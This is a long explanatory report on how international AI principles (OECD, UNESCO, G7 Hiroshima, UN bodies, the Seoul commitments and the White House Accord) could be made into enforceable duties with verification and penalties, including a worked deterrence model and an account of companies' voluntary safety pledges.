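# Enforcing international principles for advanced AI: binding rules, verification and penalties

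## What it takes to turn an AI principle into an enforceable duty

Governments and companies have adopted many international principles for artificial intelligence (AI), which are general statements of how people should develop and use the technology, such as "be transparent" or "be accountable". The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was the first such standard that governments agreed among themselves. The United Nations and the G7 group of large economies have issued principles too. The law firm White & Case points out that none of these texts imposes a legal obligation on businesses. A company that ignores them may damage its reputation, but it faces no fine or loss of market under the principles themselves.

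A principle leaves open what counts as a breach, so enforcement needs a duty, which is a specific act that a named party must do or avoid. A duty is binding if it creates a legal obligation, even if breaching it carries no penalty. A penalty is any adverse consequence that others impose for a breach, such as a public finding, a fine, lost trade or, at the extreme, the use of force. A regime is a set of international rules and the bodies that monitor, interpret and enforce them.

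Most international AI initiatives were still soft law (non-binding instruments such as recommendations and codes of conduct) when Baker (2024) surveyed the options for binding controls in *International law and advanced AI*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI agreements and found a group of researchers who consider treaties infeasible in the near term, because the United States, China and the EU disagree on policy and ratification is slow. These researchers would start with declarations and standards, which might lead to treaties later. Nuclear history supports their concern about speed, since by Baker's account states needed more than ten years from the first UN discussions to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

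A framework convention is a compromise in which states first ratify a treaty with broad obligations, then fill in the details through later agreements called protocols. This turns principles into duties within a binding treaty, but only if the parties later agree on the protocols.

### How international law reaches states and companies

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The basic rules for treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). According to the International Trade Centre's profile of the convention, it codifies customary law, the rules that states already treat as binding whether or not a treaty contains them.

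A state usually consents to a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, formally accepting the treaty as law. Under some treaties, a signature alone is enough. Between the two steps, the state is a signatory and owes little beyond not defeating the treaty's object and purpose. It can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. Once the state has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force, the state is a party. It must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its national law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that stays out owes nothing under the treaty unless it accepts an obligation in writing or the rule becomes customary law.

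Treaties do not normally bind companies, which build almost all frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The parties to a treaty instead promise to pass national laws, which national regulators and courts apply to the companies within their jurisdiction. Baker notes that a treaty could also place duties directly on corporations. This is less common, and states would probably still do most of the enforcement. International courts offer little help in enforcing duties on companies. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears disputes only between states.

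A rule for an AI developer therefore takes two layers of law, a treaty that binds the state and a national statute that binds the company, and one can be broken without the other. A company that hides an accident breaks the statute, but its home state has not necessarily broken the treaty. Under the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. This includes the conduct of its ministries, legislature and courts, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It does not include an independent company hiding an accident, so the state is in breach only if it failed to meet its own obligations, for instance by never passing the statute or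 by refusing to apply it.

### What states can do to a violator

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that international regimes mostly enforce their rules by outcasting, in which other states deny a violator the benefits of cooperation and membership. Their examples include the World Trade Organization, the international postal union and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Sceptics have long concluded that international law is not really law because it has no army or police of its own, and Hathaway and Shapiro reply that this mistakes the modern state's way of enforcing rules for the only way. They concede that outcasting works only where there are benefits to withhold, and that it favours powerful states over weak ones.

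General international law gives states several tools even when a treaty contains no penalties. The mildest is a claim under the rules of state responsibility. The violator must stop the wrongful act and make full reparation, which means restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation for what it cannot restore and, where neither is enough, giving "satisfaction", such as an apology. The amount of compensation depends on the injury. If a state failed to make a developer report an accident and no other state can show damage, the likely remedy is an acknowledgement or an expression of regret. The Articles on State Responsibility, which set out these rules, are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams, 2002).

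If the violator does not respond, an injured state may take countermeasures. It stops performing, for a time, an obligation that it owes to the violator, such as landing rights under an aviation agreement. Outside this setting that would be a breach of its own. In its commentary the International Law Commission (2001) treats countermeasures as inducement and not punishment, and most of their limits follow from that:

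- They must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve force or override fundamental human rights.
- The injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- It must stop once the violator has complied.

The injured state also judges for itself whether a breach occurred, and if it responds after getting the facts or the law wrong, it becomes the violator. But it can suspend a different kind of obligation from the one the other side broke. This matters for AI safety because withholding its own accident reports in reply would leave both countries worse informed.

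This scheme has a gap for AI, because poor supervision of developers in one country may endanger everyone without injuring any other state in particular. Any party to a treaty that protects a collective interest may demand that a violator stop. But whether an uninjured party may take countermeasures is controversial, and the Commission left the point open.

States have more freedom with retorsion, the legal term for unfriendly but lawful conduct, such as ending voluntary aid or restricting diplomatic contact. Refusing to sell AI chips to a violator is retorsion as long as no agreement obliges the state to sell, so it requires no finding of breach.

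Another response is to suspend the treaty. Under the United Nations convention, this requires a material breach, which means either unlawfully repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. One late report is unlikely to qualify. The other parties can then suspend the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, as cheating on a limit to AI training might, each of them may suspend its own obligations. This remedy is awkward for a safety treaty because it also frees the law-abiding parties to resume the dangerous activity the treaty was meant to prevent.

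The Security Council has the strongest powers. Under the United Nations Charter, it can find a threat to the peace and then order members to cut economic relations, communications and transport links with a state. If those measures are inadequate, it can authorise military action. Its decisions bind all UN members, but they need nine of fifteen votes and the agreement of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but no such rule covers sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. This includes the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers.

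### From transparency to a reporting deadline

The OECD transparency principle shows how far a typical AI principle is from anything these tools could enforce. Under it, developers and other "AI actors" should give "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" and consistent with current technical knowledge. The information should help people understand AI systems, know when they are dealing with one and challenge outputs that harm them. These aims are sensible, but the principle sets no deadline, names no regulator to receive the information and doesn't list what it must contain, so two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the same company had complied.

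Hathaway and Shapiro describe law as an enforcement chain, in which each rule backs up the one before it. The chain starts with a conduct rule, such as a ban on parking in front of a fire hydrant. The next rule requires a driver who breaks the ban to pay a ticket, and another lets officials impound the car if the driver does not pay. A transparency principle needs the same kind of chain to be enforceable.

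Suppose a treaty requires its parties to pass laws making every developer of a frontier model report serious incidents to its national regulator within ten days. (Baker suggests a mandatory warning system for AI security incidents as one possible control.) The drafters have to define "serious incident", perhaps as a death, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over a running system. They also have to say when the ten days begin. If they begin only when senior managers know of the incident, a company gains by keeping those managers ignorant, so a careful drafter would count from when the company knew or should have known.

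The next requirement is evidence, which is hard to get because the breach is a failure to report. A regulator that receives no report cannot tell whether nothing happened or the company hid something. It needs other sources, such as system logs, staff messages, customer complaints and whistleblowers. It also needs legal power to demand records and a rule against destroying them.

Someone must then decide whether the company breached the duty. Usually, the regulator sends the company its allegations, hears the reply, and decides whether the event met the definition, when the reporting period began, and whether a report arrived by the tenth day. Because the principle has been turned into a duty, the regulator does not have to judge whether the company is "transparent" in general.

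A finding leads to a penalty, such as a fine and an order to file the missing report. The company can appeal to a court, which may uphold, reduce or cancel the fine. The legislature has to decide whether the company must pay during the appeal. If appeals take years and suspend payment, even a large fine may have little effect.

The treaty adds a second chain of enforcement above the national one. If the regulator ignores plain evidence against a favoured national company, another member state can allege that the regulator's state has broken the treaty. It can take the case to the International Court of Justice only if both states have consented, by special agreement, by a clause in the treaty (more than 300 treaties contain one) or by general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. The judgment binds both states, and neither can appeal.

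The accountability principle can be made enforceable in the same way. The OECD placed traceability and risk management under this principle when it revised the text in 2024, and both can become duties. A law might require developers to keep records of training data, safety tests and release decisions for ten years, and to give them to an auditor within a week of a request. A missing record would then be evidence of a breach. The auditor would report it, the regulator would make the finding, and a fine and a right of appeal would follow as before. The fine for a missing record also needs to be at least as high as the fine for what the record would have proved, because otherwise a guilty company would benefit from losing it.

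### Six questions for any regime

The same six questions apply to a voluntary pledge, a national statute and a treaty.

1. Whom does the rule bind? It may bind states, companies or both, and it usually covers only some of them. Many AI proposals draw the line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.
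2. To what duty? The wording has to be exact enough for an outsider to tell compliance from breach.
3. How do others detect a breach? Lawyers call this verification. It can rest on self-reporting, audits, inspections, whistleblowers or technical monitoring.
4. Who decides that a breach has occurred? It may be a regulator, a court, a treaty body or the other parties, and it matters whether the accused has a vote.
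5. What is the penalty, and who can actually collect it?
6. How can a violator escape?

A state can avoid a treaty's duties by declining to join, or limit them by joining with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies some provisions for that state. Reservations are allowed unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose. A party can also leave, and many treaties say how. Where a treaty is silent, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows exit only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. Leaving does not cancel obligations that arose earlier, but AI can change a lot in a year, and a state that plans to leave can use the notice period to prepare.

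Companies can also avoid the rules by moving training to a country outside the treaty or by keeping it just under a compute threshold. Staying under the threshold gets easier as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Most proposals would therefore have officials revise the threshold regularly.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a breach only if it makes the breach a bad bet. Let G be the gain from breaking the duty, F the full cost of the penalty and p the probability that the violator ends up bearing it. A violator can expect to lose p × F on average, so the penalty deters only if

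p × F > G.

Suppose a company would gain €200 million by hiding an incident, because disclosure would delay a product launch. If it has a one-in-four chance of being penalised, the penalty must exceed €800 million (€200 million ÷ 0.25) to deter it. A fine of €400 million is twice the gain, but its expected cost is only €100 million, so the company would still do better by staying silent.

The probability of a penalty, p, depends on the earlier steps in enforcement. Suppose the regulator detects half of all hidden incidents, proves a breach in two thirds of the cases it detects, and wins three quarters of the appeals against its penalties, with every penalty appealed. Then p is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one quarter. If better monitoring caught every incident and nothing else changed, p would rise to one half and the necessary penalty would fall to just over €400 million. Legislators often find it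 easier to raise the maximum fine, but the necessary penalty can exceed a legal cap or what the company is able to pay. The regulator can then still raise p by detecting more incidents, proving more of its cases or losing fewer appeals.

F includes more than the fine. An order for market withdrawal, which removes a model from sale or use in a jurisdiction, can cost a developer more than any fine if the market is large. Reparation between states, however, may be less than the gain from a breach even when payment is certain, because it is based on the victim's injury. A state that gained €200 million from a breach and caused €50 million of provable damage would owe €50 million.

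### Where the formula fails

The condition compares the penalty with the violator's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. This is tolerable when money can repair the damage. Some experts believe that a loss of human control over advanced AI could lead to human extinction, though Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely or how near this is. No payment afterwards would repair harm on that scale, so a fine that deterred 99 out of 100 developers would still fail if the remaining one caused the disaster.

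Other violators cannot pay a penalty large enough to deter them. A start-up with €100 million in assets can lose no more than that, however large the statutory penalty. With the same one-in-four chance of a penalty, its expected loss is at most €25 million, far below a gain of €200 million. Investors who are not liable for a bankrupt company's debts have even less to fear.

The formula fits states worst. A government may see a lead in AI as a matter of national survival and refuse to weigh it against any penalty, and the officials who choose to break a treaty seldom suffer the consequences themselves. Fear of a rival can also matter more than any penalty. If two governments each expect the other to cheat, both have a reason to neglect safety. Scholars also disagree about whether penalties or assistance do more to get states to comply.

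Because of these failures, some regimes try to prevent breaches as well as punish them. Baker describes several ways to do this. States could require notice to the other parties before anyone trains an advanced system, or make training depend on their approval. They could also forbid the release of a system until it passes agreed safety tests, or deny chips to states that break the rules. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risk were unacceptable.

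A system of prior approval must settle in advance whether developers have to show that a model is safe or governments have to show that it is dangerous, while a system of fines can leave this until later. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show danger before they step in, and wants tests clear enough to persuade the public. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted an AI treaty, would make the developer produce evidence of safety, as is common in other high-risk industries. This approach protects better against unforeseen disasters, but it is hard to apply fairly because the science is immature. The UK's AI safety institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe, and Miotti and Wasil accept that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions. A regulator would therefore have to either refuse almost every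 developer or approve models on evidence it knows to be incomplete.

Preventive rules still need penalties, since a developer can train a model without seeking approval. But the breach comes earlier, when inspectors may be able to halt the training run.

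## OECD, G7 and UN principles: wide agreement without penalties

The OECD's AI principles have served as a model for several later texts. When the OECD revised them in May 2024, they had 47 adherents, counting the European Union as one. Adherents include the United States and some countries outside the OECD, such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. China is not an adherent, but it endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's at the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka. The OECD expects adherents to do their utmost to follow the principles, but cannot compel them.

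The accountability principle is as loose as the transparency principle. It states that developers and other AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. It does not specify to whom, so a developer could reasonably claim to satisfy it by answering to a regulator, to its customers or only to its own board.

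The OECD follows up with governments, not companies. Within five years of the revision, and at least every ten years after that, one of its committees must report to its council on how adherents are carrying out the recommendation. Between reports, staff track national policies in a public database, the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, which the OECD plans to expand. The database shows whether a government has an AI policy, but not whether any company has changed its behaviour. The OECD has no procedure for finding an adherent in breach.

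### Similar words, different duties

The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. They included China but not the United States, which rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

UNESCO's follow-up has a firmer legal basis than the OECD's. UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, obliges members to put each recommendation before their national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done. These duties are procedural, so a state that submits the recommendation and reports on it has met them, even if it lets its companies ignore the recommendation.

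China's main statement is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Like the OECD and UNESCO texts, it favours AI systems that people can understand and ways to hold someone accountable for them. Applying the three texts to the same case shows their differences.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to turn down a loan. Under the OECD principles, the bank should give the applicant enough information to challenge the result and, "where feasible and useful", plain information about the data and logic behind it. Under the UNESCO recommendation, the bank should tell the applicant that it used an algorithm, give reasons for the decision, and let the applicant make a case to a designated employee who can correct it. China's initiative contains nothing specific for the applicant. Under it, developers should make their systems explainable and build technology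 that people can review, monitor and trace, but it doesn't specify who does the reviewing, so a state regulator could do all of it.

All sides might sign a treaty clause that said only "parties shall ensure transparency" without taking on a common duty. For example, a bank that gave its records to a government office and told the customer nothing could comply in one country but not in another.

There is also a conflict over enforcement. China's initiative opposes both exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Refusing to sell chips to a violator is that kind of measure.

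The two leading AI powers are meanwhile gathering separate groups of states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. It also summarises a closed meeting where experts noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and saw more display than clear commitment. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group formed to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, and its founding declaration is not binding.

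### The Hiroshima code of conduct

In October 2023 G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It was the main product of a process they began at their Hiroshima summit that May. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, lists the code's eleven voluntary actions. They include identifying risks, watching for vulnerabilities after release, reporting publicly on AI systems, sharing information, securing models and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

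In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor "voluntary application" of the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* therefore covers only organisations that choose to implement the code. The OECD opened the framework in February 2025, after a pilot with 20 organisations. Companies answer questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk identification, governance and the labelling of AI content. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's observatory, explains that companies describe their practices in their own words. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each company's name, and warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

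Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) named thirteen companies that had committed to report. Twelve of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the 17 organisations in the first wave of reports that April, but Amazon was not. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD. One came from Fayston Preparatory School, which suggests that the scheme is open to a wide range of organisations.

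The reports were informative but hard to compare. The OECD (2025) analysed the first ones and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the answers varied widely, partly because the reporting tool had so little structure.

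Even in a well-structured report, a company can truthfully write that it tests every model before release without saying what the tests found or whether it has ever held a model back because of them. The OECD has no power to inspect the company or demand its records. A company that lies may violate national laws against misleading the public, but any penalty would come from those laws, not from the code. The sample of companies that report is also skewed, because developers with poor practices have the least reason to volunteer.

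The OECD launched a second version of the framework in May 2026. It is simpler, asks different questions of developers and of businesses that use their models, and is meant to attract smaller firms. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under it by the launch, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Amazon, according to the OECD (2026). The list did not include Meta, any of the leading Chinese developers, or Anthropic and Google, which had both filed in the first round. Companies not on the list could still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

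A company that files nothing faces no fine, investigation or formal finding. It is left out of the OECD's next review, for which the cut-off was 1 September 2026, and its name does not appear on the website. Its absence might hurt the company if almost every developer took part, because customers could then ask why it was missing, but with 25 reports from around the world, few people would notice.

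Political support for the scheme has also weakened among G7 leaders. The G7's digital ministers welcomed the new version in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. Three weeks later the leaders met at Évian in France, where AI executives joined one of their lunches. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the texts the leaders issued.

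### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations includes far more countries than the G7, but its two new AI bodies have no power over states or companies. The General Assembly created both without a vote in August 2025, in a resolution that covers only civilian AI (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

The first body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their task is to write an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report assessing existing research. They have no mandate to inspect laboratories or judge whether governments have kept their commitments.

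In its first report, in mid-2026, the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, kept to the evidence and made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. The panel also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary. A treaty without those two countries would therefore leave out about 90% of that capacity, even if every other country joined.

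The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies and other groups for at most two days a year. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by calling for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to verify risks, in a speech published as the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The meeting's two co-chairs produced a non-binding summary of the discussions and areas of emerging agreement.

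In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since most have no frontier developer to regulate and many lack computing power. But it makes them less likely to put diplomatic effort into penalties for a few foreign companies.

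The next session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which is the closest the mandate comes to negotiation. The Dialogue is not guaranteed to continue after that session.

### Bridgetown: what Guterres asked for and what the summit adopted

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres called on member states there to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

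allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carried the UN's own news report, quoted a milder request from the same day, for states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, along with support for countries that need help to apply them. Starting talks within a year is plausible. Finishing them would be remarkably fast by the standards of arms control or nuclear safety.

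Guterres described the framework as "principles-based", so states could answer his call with another set of principles. He did not ask for a treaty on civilian AI or name a penalty. His language on lethal autonomous weapons was much stronger, and the next day at the UN Security Council he again urged states to negotiate a "legally binding instrument" on them.

The summit's appeals were narrower than either version of his request and created no duty, overseer or deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Barbados's prime minister,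 Mia Mottley. This was probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister said the summit had heeded that call.

Two leaders did suggest consequences for companies. Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also said her government should buy a model only if it could cut that model off in an emergency. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed making access to markets depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a recent declaration by governments and AI companies. Macron's proposal would attach a serious penalty to a voluntary text if large markets adopted it. Barbados would find it hard to impose Mottley's proposals alone, since a developer could give up sales there at little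 cost. A group of small states buying together would have more leverage.

At the Security Council on 24 November, Guterres argued that companies that build AI systems must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reported that he repeated his call for common baselines and independent oversight. Aviation is a demanding comparison because its regulators can ground an aircraft, whereas a speech in an open debate binds nobody. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline.

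### How the principles enter national law

Governments can give these texts legal force by copying parts of them into statutes, as the EU did with the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD revised its definition in late 2023, while EU lawmakers were finishing the AI Act, and the two definitions are now almost the same. Both describe a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce results, which may be anything from a forecast or a piece of text to a decision about a person. The definition helps determine which products fall under the Act, and so which companies regulators can fine. The EU's legislature, not the OECD, wrote the Act's duties and fines.

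Japan made the Hiroshima texts part of its national policy without adding a penalty. In April 2024 its government issued AI guidelines for business that include the Hiroshima principles and code for developers of advanced systems. In 2025 parliament passed an AI promotion law that requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can give companies advice and guidance, but the law contains no fines.

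### Whether soft principles lead to binding rules

Supporters of soft law see these texts as a first stage. At an event on inclusive AI policy that the Global Network Initiative wrote up, the moderator argued that norms, standards and meetings like the Global Dialogue can give direction "while regulation follows". States that would refuse a treaty may accept a principle, get used to the vocabulary and learn what reporting involves. Guterres said the UN's July Dialogue also brought in 111 countries that had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

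The OECD has a good precedent for turning non-binding principles into binding rules. In 1994 it adopted a non-binding recommendation against bribing foreign officials. Three years later its members and a few other states signed a convention that requires each party to make such bribery a crime. The recommendation helped, but a powerful government also had a commercial reason to want a binding rule. The United States had banned its own companies from paying these bribes since 1977, and it wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rule.

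That motive is weaker in AI. The United States has no comparable federal law on frontier models, so it has less reason to want rivals to bear the same costs. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and might like others to match it, but in 2026 it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

Critics worry that voluntary schemes take the place of law. A government under pressure to regulate can point to a code and published reports, and companies can argue that a statute would duplicate them. In June 2025 CAIDP, which supports the Hiroshima process, told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It asked the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI. That December, the G7's digital ministers credited the Hiroshima reporting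 framework with "reinforcing accountability" through "voluntary actions by AI providers".

The evidence that voluntary codes replace laws is suggestive at best. Proving it would take a case in which a government dropped or weakened a law because a voluntary code existed, and the ministers' praise doesn't show that. The company reports suggest the opposite. Hersey noticed that the companies filing them emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, so a law with fines was already shaping the practices they described in a voluntary report.

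The case for soft law as a first step towards binding rules is stronger for definitions than for penalties. EU lawmakers put the OECD's wording into the AI Act within months because they had already decided to regulate and needed a definition. Seven years of principles have not led to penalties where no legislature wanted them. In the second version of the Hiroshima framework, the OECD shortened the form and invited more organisations to fill it in, but did not add audits or a duty to report, either of which would have moved the framework towards enforcement.

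## Company pledges: Seoul, the White House Accord and the Paris Call

AI developers have also made their own safety pledges, usually at a summit or alongside a head of government. Some are more specific than the Hiroshima code, and a few include a deadline. All are voluntary and apply only to the companies that sign them.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, had joined by February 2025.

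Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. It also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, and to tell the public how it was carrying out the commitments unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

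The pledge to publish a framework by a certain date is a real duty, because anyone can check whether a company has done it. The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous is weaker, because the company picks the threshold, tests the model and judges the result. A company that sets its thresholds high enough can keep this promise without changing its plans.

In an earlier pledge, made at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments, but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

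### Did the companies keep them?

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. By that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline. xAI met it only in form, with a February 2025 draft that applied to unspecified future models. The company promised a revised version within three months but took six.

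Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the other frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

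The companies never agreed in Seoul to meet the standards of other industries, so a low score does not prove that they broke a promise. The missing pause thresholds are more serious, because without them nobody outside a company can tell when its promise not to develop a model applies.

These grades are for documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence of conduct under an earlier set of pledges, which companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. It scores 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company disclosed nothing relevant, so a company with excellent security could score zero by keeping quiet about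 it. Any assessment that relies on public information has this problem.

The one prominent accusation of a breach ended without a ruling because no one had the authority to make one. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a short first safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments require openness but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so both sides could defend their position.

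### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safety measures. It dropped that unilateral promise when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026.

The old policy had affected Anthropic's behaviour when following it was only moderately burdensome. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with extra safeguards against that use and against theft of the weights. Anthropic could still sell the model under those safeguards, whereas a pause in training would have let competitors overtake it.

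*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives several reasons for the change. If Anthropic stopped development while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some safeguards it had planned for later models, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers, were probably beyond any one company. Governments had also been slow to act on safety.

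In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It would still consider delaying development if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It separately set out the measures it thought the whole industry should adopt.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, since a pause by one company does little for safety if others soon build the same thing. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Other developers had already allowed themselves a similar exception. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each company's restraint depends on the others', a shared rule could be more durable than separate pledges, provided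 each company believed the rule would bind its competitors.

Anthropic was able to escape its pledge without breaking it because it could change the text itself. It did so publicly and needed no approval from any government or other signatory, whereas a state leaving a treaty usually has to give notice. The company had also promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. It is debatable whether the new policy is consistent with that promise, and the Seoul signatories created no body to decide.

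### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They agreed to four layers of control over frontier models: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* described the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

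The White House added deadlines on 3 December. The six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

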